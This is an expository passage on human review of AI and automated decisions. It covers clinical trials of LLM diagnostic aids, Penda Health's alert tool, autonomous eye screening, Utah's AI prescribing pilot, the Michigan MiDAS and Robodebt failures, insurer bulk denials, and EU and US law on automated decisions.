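The trial that most directly tested the order of judgement on doctors is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). It gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The system could also produce a table that compared the physician's diagnoses with the AI's and criticised each one.

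Both groups scored higher than physicians without AI. The group that saw the AI first scored 3 points higher than the group that answered first, but the confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Among physicians who answered first, the score for those decisions rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

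Judging first may still protect physicians against wrong output, despite these results. The AI's advice contained no planted errors, and the AI alone scored far higher than unaided physicians, so readily accepting its advice was a good policy. In the answer-first group, the AI also tended to copy the physician's answer, so it had less to add. Hiding that answer from the AI would make the test fairer. Some of the answer-first group's gain may also have come from physicians correcting errors they would have caught on a second look without help.

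There is limited evidence that judging a case before seeing the AI's answer helps experts when the AI is wrong, and doing so didn't improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. Recording experts' first answers is still useful because it lets an organisation measure how selectively they switch to the AI's answer.

### Explanations

An LLM can justify a wrong diagnosis as plausibly as a right one by mentioning the findings that fit and omitting those that don't, so a doctor who judges the diagnosis by how convincing the explanation sounds will learn little about whether it is right. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often don't examine explanations and take the presence of one as a general sign of competence.

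An explanation is more useful when it points to something the expert can check faster than she could redo the case. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI stated that a patient had a fever. One physician had to check only one number in the case notes, the recorded temperature, to notice that 99.6 °F was too low to count as a fever. But checking what an explanation mentions can't reveal what it leaves out, so this works best when any explanation of a wrong answer must include a visibly false step.

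*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested three formats for GPT-4's advice on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and images. Some radiologists had no AI. The others saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Where the table gives a range, its two ends are the rates for output with correct and incorrect explanations. "Followed" means that the radiologist gave the AI's first diagnosis.

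| Format | AI's first diagnosis right | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The study concludes that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify the AI's errors, and it clearly helped more than seeing the list. Compared with seeing the diagnosis alone, it made physicians slightly more likely to follow correct answers but no less likely to follow wrong ones.

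The radiologists don't seem to have relied much on checking the steps. They followed a correct diagnosis 94% of the time when the reasoning behind it was faulty and 91% of the time when it was sound. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had also made GPT-4 more accurate, so the radiologists who saw that format received better advice. The format kept its advantage after adjustment for this, but not in an analysis restricted to cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong.

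The list did worst on selectivity. It contained the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, but radiologists usually chose the first item even when it was wrong. Five named options may seem exhaustive, which would discourage a radiologist from thinking of a sixth. The experiment didn't record radiologists' diagnoses before they saw the AI's, so some who appeared to follow it would have reached the same answer anyway.

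### Confidence signals

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Suppose two AI systems are each right in 75 of 100 cases, and both are calibrated:

| | Stated confidence | Cases | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 75% | 100 | 75 |
| System B, confident cases | 95% | 60 | 57 |
| System B, doubtful cases | 45% | 40 | 18 |

System A's confidence is accurate but gives the expert no way to tell which outputs are wrong. If she is right 70% of the time alone, the best she can do with system A is follow it every time and be right in 75 cases. With system B, she could follow the 60 confident outputs and use her own judgement in the other 40. If she were also right in 70% of those 40, she would be right in 85 cases altogether.

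Stated confidence can help even if it is badly calibrated. If system B showed 99% confidence for the first 60 cases and 90% for the rest, it would be overconfident about both groups, but an expert who had learned to treat 90% as a warning could do just as well. Confidence does need to separate right output from wrong, and to do so in cases where the expert can improve on the AI. If the 40 doubtful cases were hard for her too, and she got only 40% of them right, relying on her own judgment there would leave her with 73 correct answers overall, fewer than if she had followed the AI in every case.

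LLMs have sometimes given high confidence ratings to their most serious errors. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) tested three models on explaining radiology reports to patients. GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for 93.8% of its safety-critical errors, Grok for all of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 61.5%. A reader who questioned only output rated below 8 would have caught about 6% of GPT-4o mini's safety-critical errors and none of Grok's. Newer models may do better.

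A useful signal must also change what people do. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some volunteers saw a note when the AI was unsure, but they did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

### Deciding when to show the output

A more drastic remedy is to keep output from the expert when it is unlikely to help. A system could divide the work like this:

1. The AI assesses the case and estimates how likely its answer is to be right.
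2. If the estimate is above a very high threshold, the AI's answer takes effect and nobody reviews the case.
3. Otherwise, the expert judges the case without seeing the output and records an answer.
4. If the AI agrees with her, or disagrees with little confidence, the system shows nothing and her answer stands.
5. If the AI disagrees with enough confidence, the system shows its answer and she reconsiders.

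In step 2 the AI makes the decision, as in the screening programmes where software cleared scans. In the remaining steps it supports the expert's decisions, and it interrupts her much less than it would by showing her every output. The threshold in step 5 determines whether the interruptions are worth her attention.

In the screening example with 10,000 people, the system could alert the expert only when she has cleared someone whom the AI considers ill. If their errors are independent, she would get about 959 alerts, of which 18 would be right, or one in 53. She would probably soon start to dismiss them. With a stricter threshold, the AI might detect 60% of ill people and wrongly flag 0.5% of healthy ones. She would then get about 59 alerts, of which 12 would be right. The system would miss 6 of the 18 people caught at the original threshold, but she would have reason to take each alert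 seriously.

A threshold on the AI's confidence does not account for how likely the expert is to be wrong. Amin and colleagues point out that one method for designing such rules assumes that a person's chance of being right depends only on the probability the AI gives. That assumption usually fails when the person and the AI rely on overlapping evidence.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate how seeing the AI's output affects people's decisions. Some people judge each case without the output and others judge it with the output. One statistical model then predicts how often people err without it, and another predicts how often they err with it. If the predicted error rate is 30% without the output and 10% with it, showing it reduces errors by 20 percentage points. If the rate rises from 10% without the output to 25% with it, the system should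 hide it. When showing output takes substantial resources, the best policy is to show it where it reduces errors most.

These estimates can be wrong, so a system that uses them may do worse than one that never shows anything. In two user studies, decisions made with the method were better than, or about as good as, those people made when they chose when to see the output. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people followed the output less when it appeared without their asking, which would be a drawback for any alert system.

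*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the user set limits on two kinds of failure. In the simplest version, a doctor lists the diagnoses she considers possible and the AI returns its own list. The user might require that the AI drop the true diagnosis at most 5% of the time when it is on the doctor's list, and add it at least 70% of the time when it is not. The AI keeps its list as short as possible within these limits.

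A version for longer conversations adjusts its thresholds once the true answer to each case is known. It stayed within the limits in simulated medical conversations and in a study of crowd workers who solved picture puzzles. But the guarantee covers only what is on the AI's list, and a doctor may still choose the wrong item. The method also can't be used where nobody learns the true answer, as when a judge detains a defendant.

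### How clinicians respond when the AI withholds its answer

Simulations of these systems usually assume that when the AI withholds its answer, people decide as they would without the AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in the US. Each saw nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Three common causes of the condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a patient may have more than one. The AI scored each cause separately, and the clinicians decided which to treat.

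All the clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a randomly chosen half saw every AI score. For the other half, the system withheld the wrong scores and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. On the conditions for which the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its scores. Withholding the scores recovered only part of this loss.

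Clinicians who saw the message also left significantly more conditions untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They had all confirmed beforehand that the message didn't mean the patient was free of the condition. Perhaps they still took a missing score as a negative one, much as mammogram readers seem to treat an unmarked area as clear. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment for these patients.

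A system used in a hospital would probably do worse because it would have to predict which of its scores were wrong. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold.

### Penda Health: interrupting only for likely errors

Clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya use a tool with selective display, AI Consult, when treating real patients. In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda rebuilt the tool to check every visit in the background. When a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, an LLM reviews the notes so far. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red pop-up requires her to acknowledge a possible serious error before she continues. She may still leave her decision unchanged, and clinicians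 at first often ignored the alerts.

Timing mattered as well as severity. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which the tool helped in time. Njeri, a clinician, says it helped her detect an infant's heart murmur that she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

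*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* compares the tool's final colour with the judgement of independent physicians, who knew nothing about the tool. The table shows how often the physicians found an error.

| Final colour | Diagnosis | Treatment | Choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours distinguished better decisions from worse ones on diagnosis and treatment, but not on the choice of tests. A green tick was weak reassurance, since the physicians found an error in a fifth of the diagnoses and a third of the treatments marked with a green tick. The physicians agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, which may have obscured differences between the colours.

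The study covered 39,849 visits, and Penda randomly chose which clinicians had the tool. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues, and neither difference was statistically significant. After Penda made the tool faster and began coaching, the reductions were 16% and 13%. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians whose alerts were hidden. The physicians rated only written notes, so better record-keeping could explain part of the improvement.

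The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, which included no such coaching, also found better notes with the tool. The odds that reviewers considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high as without it, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate was about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to 1 more.

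The trial therefore doesn't establish that patients benefited, although it makes a large effect unlikely. It followed patients for only 14 days, which is too short to capture the full benefit of finding something like a heart defect.

Neither study shows that clinicians became better at telling good alerts from bad ones. The earlier review of Kenyan consultations suggests that clinicians filter out only some of the bad advice. Most of the protection against bad advice in the trial probably came from the quality of the tool's alerts, since reviewers judged only 4% of the red ones unsafe or inappropriate.

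### Costs in time and skill

The remedies differ greatly in what they ask of the expert and in how realistically researchers have tested them:

| Remedy | Cost in time | Likely effect on skill | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | About 1 minute more per case than seeing the AI first | Keeps unaided judgement in practice | Lay volunteers, and doctors with written or recorded cases |
| Step-by-step reasoning | About 190 words to read, compared with 60 | Unknown | Radiologists with published cases |
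| Stated confidence | Very little | Unknown | Lay volunteers |
| Withholding likely errors | Little | Keeps some practice, on the withheld cases | Hospital clinicians with written cases |
| Alerts for likely errors | No clear increase in visit length | First drafts improved | Clinicians treating patients |

Judging first took physicians about a minute longer in the trial by Everett and colleagues, with cases averaging 688 seconds when they answered first and 631 when they saw the AI first. The difference was not statistically significant until the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, which raised it to 92 seconds. A delay of this length is modest for a difficult diagnosis but impractical for a radiologist who reads a mammogram in half a minute.

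At Penda, the median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, and the LLM cost about four US cents per patient. Clinicians may also have learned from using the tool. During the earlier study, the share of visits in which its first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who didn't. Clinicians who saw the alerts were apparently avoiding some errors before the tool flagged them, though they may also have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts. Nobody tested how they performed after the tool was removed.

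## AI systems that decide without real human review of each case

Explanations, selective alerts and having experts judge a case before they see the AI's output all rely on an expert reviewing the case. When an AI's output takes effect without that review, nobody can correct a mistake before it reaches the patient or claimant, so someone has to find it afterwards.

An AI also repeats its mistakes, because it treats similar cases alike. If it can't recognise a kind of tumour that one patient in 1,000 has, it will clear all of those patients in every clinic that uses it, and it may clear them again at their next visit. When twenty radiologists share a clinic's scans, they have different weaknesses, so a patient whose tumour one would overlook may well be assigned to another who would see it. The AI's consistency does help after someone recognises the mistake, because the organisation can search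 its records for everyone affected and correct the software once.

### How mistakes come to light

An organisation can look for errors by asking experts to re-examine a sample of decisions, comparing decisions with what happened later, or waiting for appeals. A sample can reveal both misses and false alarms, but it has to be large if such errors are rare. Outcomes may take years to appear. Appeals are easy to gather, but they come only from people who know about a decision, object to it and can manage the procedure.

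A person whom the AI has wrongly cleared usually has nothing to object to:

| The AI looks for | A false alarm comes to light when | A miss stays hidden because |
|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | A specialist examines the patient and finds none | The patient feels well and goes home |
| Benefit fraud | The accused claimant learns of the finding and contests it | The fraudster keeps quiet |
| Unnecessary treatment | The patient or doctor appeals against the refusal | The patient gets the treatment and the doctor gets paid |

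An organisation that adjusts its system only in response to complaints will hear mostly about false alarms. It may then raise the threshold for a positive result, which would reduce complaints but increase the misses that nobody reports. Programmes that let software clear low-risk mammograms have the same problem.

### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Regular screening prevents most of the harm, but many patients never see an eye specialist. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. A staff member at a primary-care clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient needs a specialist. According to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic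 productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, the software makes the diagnosis without human oversight, and a patient with a negative result should return for retesting in 12 months.

The authorisation rested on *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary-care clinics. The researchers compared the software's results with a specialist reading centre's grading of more extensive images taken by certified photographers. The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%, although the confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 81.8%. It could give a result for 96.1% of participants.

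In the trial, 23.8% of participants had more than mild disease. At those rates, 1,000 people with usable images would divide like this:

| | Referred | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With disease | 208 | 30 | 238 |
| Without disease | 71 | 691 | 762 |
| Total | 279 | 721 | 1,000 |

Specialists who examine the 279 referred patients will find the 71 false alarms fairly soon. Nobody examines the 721 who were cleared, although one in 24 of them has the disease. The trial could count the missed cases only because the reading centre graded everyone's images, which ordinary clinics don't arrange.

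The yearly retest can catch patients the software missed the first time. If misses were independent from one year to the next, only about 4 of the 30 missed patients would be missed again, but they probably aren't, because the same software will examine the same eye. On the other hand, the disease may be more visible by then. Both effects matter only for patients who come back.

Later systems have made the test easier to offer. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a version of the original software for a cheaper, handheld camera. The system's manufacturer paid for a test at eight US clinics in 2023. The camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. Neither the software nor a doctor checking the same picture could detect disease outside it, so an audit of this system would need wider images.

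The most recent evaluation, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), brings together three prospective studies of another system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. It again compares the software with experts at a reading centre. Several of its authors work for the manufacturer. In a larger test in England's national screening programme, the EyeArt system detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral across 30,405 screening episodes. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that result and notes that autonomous systems improve speed and access but lose the continual feedback that clinicians' readings would provide.

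That loss may be worth accepting when patients would otherwise not be examined, because an autonomous system can be less accurate than an expert and still leave fewer people undiagnosed. The same paper cites a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. If specialists found every case among the patients they saw, but only half of patients attended, they would find 50% of the disease. Software with a sensitivity of 87% that tested everyone would find 87%.

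### Staged checks on an AI that prescribes

Utah has gone beyond AI diagnosis by letting AI systems prescribe some medicines. It first let one company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, which a doctor had originally chosen. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments.

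The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set the terms of the 12-month pilot in *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The pilot is not a state endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm, and it may give patient data without names to auditors approved by the office so they can check Nolla's results.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which human oversight decreases in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. In the first stage, the AI supports the physician's decision. From the 101st patient, the AI makes the decision, so a reviewer who finds a mistake can stop the treatment but can't prevent it from starting.

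As with the radiologist's 100 checks, finding no errors in the first 100 cases would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that 100 cases contain no errors. Finding none in all 500 would lower the limit to about 0.6%. If the service then grew to 10,000 patients, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 wrong prescriptions. A regulator might accept that for acne creams but not for a drug with dangerous interactions.

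The next table shows how likely each check is to include at least one error. The weekly sample of 50 is an assumption for illustration.

| True error rate | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | One weekly sample of 50 | Weeks of sampling for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Nearly 100% | 92% | 2 |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 39% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 5% | 60 |

A weekly sample of this size would soon reveal a system that was wrong one time in 20, but a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 could easily go unnoticed for most of the 12-month pilot. Sampling is also slow to detect a decline in performance. If the error rate rose from 1% to 3%, a week's sample would contain no errors about a fifth of the time.

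These figures assume that the physician recognises every error she sees. If she recognised only half, a clean record would be compatible with an error rate of about 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. The experiments with planted errors suggest this could happen.

The choice of cases to review matters as well as the number. Random sampling is a poor way to find a mistake that always affects the same small group, such as patients with an unusual skin condition that resembles acne. Reviewers could find it sooner by choosing unusual cases. If they sample only issued prescriptions, they will never see patients whom the AI wrongly turned away. A record of 500 clean cases applies to the version of the software that handled them, so the closer checks should resume after a substantial update.

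### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud. It followed fixed rules and didn't learn from data, so it was much simpler than the AI in the medical studies. But its decisions took effect without real human review of each case, and the state later re-examined tens of thousands of them, including ones that nobody had appealed.

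The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how it worked in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by people accused of fraud:

1. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper.
3. If no answer came, it found that the claimant had deliberately committed fraud. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant said that she hadn't meant to give false information.
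4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it intercepted her tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from her wages.

Fraud depends on intent, but the rules gave the system no way to establish what a claimant had intended. The agency demanded that Patti Jo Cahoo repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty because she hadn't answered a questionnaire in her online account. She had stopped claiming benefits the year before the agency posted it.

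Staff handled some cases, which allows a rare comparison. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gives the results of its review of findings that claimants hadn't appealed:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

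The Associated Press (2017) reported an earlier figure of 93%, based on a first batch of 22,427 automatic decisions. All these percentages are shares of fraud findings, so they don't show how often the system accused honest claimants. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many honest claimants it did not accuse. The review also didn't look for fraud that the system had missed.

The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators prevented some false accusations, but it can't show how many, because the agency didn't refer cases at random and those that went to an investigator may have contained stronger evidence. According to the agency, most of the reversed cases did involve overpayments, but the recipients hadn't intended to commit fraud.

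According to an interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had reversed 47.5% of about 14,500 fraud findings in which staff were involved. One reason for the errors is that staff applied the same rules as the computer. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks and claimed benefits for the next seven would appear to have earned wages while claiming.

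This rule accounted for the reversal of about 34% of all cases in the interim report, and the other reasons together accounted for about 13%. Adding a person did little to correct an error that the agency had written into the instructions for both the person and the machine. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer could supply weekly figures, so some claimants may have been working while they claimed.

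It can be hard to establish whether a person decided a case. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the court noted that the system's log recorded each change as automatic, and that the changes happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

A consulting firm had advised the state to have examiners review the computer's recommendations. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject a recommendation, but not to accept one. The firm had also recommended spreading wages and urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. Under those conditions, examiners might have approved many of the same accusations.

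### What appeals revealed in Michigan

Appeals corrected few of the false accusations. Claimants appealed 4,955 fraud findings, about 7% of the total, and the agency later reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have accounted for only about one in ten reversals.

The notices were partly to blame. According to the court, they didn't explain why the agency considered a false statement intentional, or mention that a claimant with good cause could appeal late. Many people learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline. The agency sent Mendyk's notices to an old address, although she acknowledged that she was responsible for updating it.

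Appeals worked much better as a warning that the whole system was faulty. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that fraud was upheld in only 8% of appeals. This low rate wasn't very misleading about the system as a whole, even though people who appeal usually have stronger cases, because 85% of the computer's unappealed findings also failed.

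Because the same rules applied to everyone, a few dozen successful appeals could have revealed the problem if someone had collected the results and looked for a common cause. *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, a later ruling by the same court, recounts that the agency's director switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The head of its policy unit testified that he had earlier advised against the rules and that nobody had acted on his advice. By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a court approved a separate $20 million settlement, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

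### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with income averaging on a larger scale. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals. The Robodebt scheme divided the yearly total by 26 and treated any difference from the reported income as evidence of a debt, as ACS's *Crude and cruel* explains. According to ACS, 526,000 people received debt notices.

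A student might earn A$26,000 from July to December, then have no income and claim benefits until the tax year ends in June. She correctly reports earning nothing in those 13 fortnights. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of them, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000. The method works well for people whose pay never changes, so a test on people with steady jobs would not have revealed the problem, but people who move on and off benefits are much less likely to have steady pay.

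Many officials passed notices without proper review, but carefully checking the arithmetic wouldn't have helped the student, because it was correct. To help her, the official would have had to question the use of averaging or obtain her payslips.

An outside review also failed to stop the scheme. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) criticised the system's usability, transparency and testing. But Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reports that the Ombudsman also thought the system could calculate debts accurately, and found that it did not produce significantly more discrepancies than the earlier manual process. Such a comparison can't detect a fault that both processes share.

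In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government continued to raise debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. In 2020, it zeroed all debts based on averaging.

False alarms had therefore come to light within about a year, as one would expect when the people affected receive a bill. Many people still struggled to contest the debts because the letters didn't explain how they had arisen, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. Those who appealed sometimes won on the right grounds. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous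 cases while the scheme remained in place.

Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept applying the method to everyone else. To help prevent this, the Royal Commission recommended that the departments identify significant tribunal decisions and alert senior officials to them, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance rulings. It also called for a clear route to review, publication of the rules behind automated decisions, and a body with the power to audit them.

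Better reporting alone would not have been enough. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the commissioner found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. Some officials had the information they needed to stop the scheme but chose to protect it. Their conduct makes Robodebt weaker evidence about automation in particular, although automation allowed the government to apply an unlawful method to hundreds of thousands of people.

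The Australian Government accepted 56 of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations in full or in principle. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes. By June 2026, Robodebt had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

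### Insurers' doctors and bulk denials

These problems can also occur when a person signs every decision but has no time to read the case. The US health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth face lawsuits alleging that software effectively decided whether to pay for treatment, although the insurers had promised that doctors or other clinical staff would.

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used software called PxDx, which checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures Cigna considered appropriate for the patient's diagnosis. When a claim didn't match, a doctor could reject it without opening the patient's file, and could sign many rejections at once.

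If those figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims, when even one minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours. They had almost no time to find anything in a file that would lead them to a different answer, so they had almost no influence on the decisions and were closer to signatories than decision-makers.

Cigna said that the reporting mischaracterised the process. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes, doesn't use AI and speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests. It added that the reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care. Reviewing claims after treatment limits the medical harm, but a patient may still have to pay the bill. Whether the software counts as AI also makes little difference to whether a doctor reviewed the claim, since fixed rules can decide cases without real human review, as they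 did in Michigan.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payment during treatment, against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only helps staff and families to plan care, and that medical directors make coverage decisions under the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

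Even if medical directors signed each decision, pressure on other staff could have made the estimate hard to overrule. STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. Such a target would discourage staff from departing from the prediction, much as Poland's employment offices discouraged advisers from changing a jobseeker's category.

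The lawsuit also alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on how often patients won their appeals, and that about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to 2 appeals and about 1.8 reversals, leaving 998 denials unchecked. In Michigan, a later review confirmed that unappealed findings were nearly as bad as appealed ones. No comparable review of UnitedHealth's denials supports the 90% figure, and the rate across all denials could be lower because patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal.

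The rulings that let the cases continue did not settle these factual disputes. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth but allowed claims for breach of contract to proceed. In March 2025 a federal court in California let parts of a case against Cigna go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a claim.

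The two sides in the UnitedHealth case have since begun exchanging evidence. FMG Law's *AI in insurance coverage decisions* reports that the court allowed the plaintiffs to seek material on governance, staff training, oversight and dealings with suppliers, because they allege that AI replaced individual clinical judgement. The most useful records would show how long reviewers spent on each case, which documents they opened and how often they departed from the prediction. As with the Durham police tool, though, the strongest test would be to give a sample of the same files to doctors who haven't seen the algorithm's output.

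## Where the law places responsibility

The insurance lawsuits turn partly on who made each decision. Several other laws also depend on whether a system supports a decision or makes one, but they draw the line in different places:

| Law | What determines how it applies | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Whether a decision rests solely on automated processing | May 2018 |
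| UK data protection law, Articles 22A–22D | Whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision | February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the system's use is high-risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US medical device law | Whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, among other criteria | December 2016 |
| California's SB 1120 | Whether an insurer refuses, delays or changes care as medically unnecessary | January 2025 |

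These laws also create different kinds of responsibility. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) separates legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. A hospital that uses software authorised by a regulator might still owe damages to a patient, and the physician might also have to answer to a licensing board.

### When a score is already a decision

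Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by EU or national law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

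Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee sign each one. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture.

Responsibility is harder to place when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some entries. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made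 the decisions.

If that argument had succeeded, nobody could have given her a full explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't have provided one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case pointed out this gap in protection.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract (judgment quoted by the law firm Michalsons). It relied on the German court's description that banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when applicants had poor scores, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). The Court of Justice sent the case back to the German court to decide whether national law provides a valid exception, and did not ban credit scoring.

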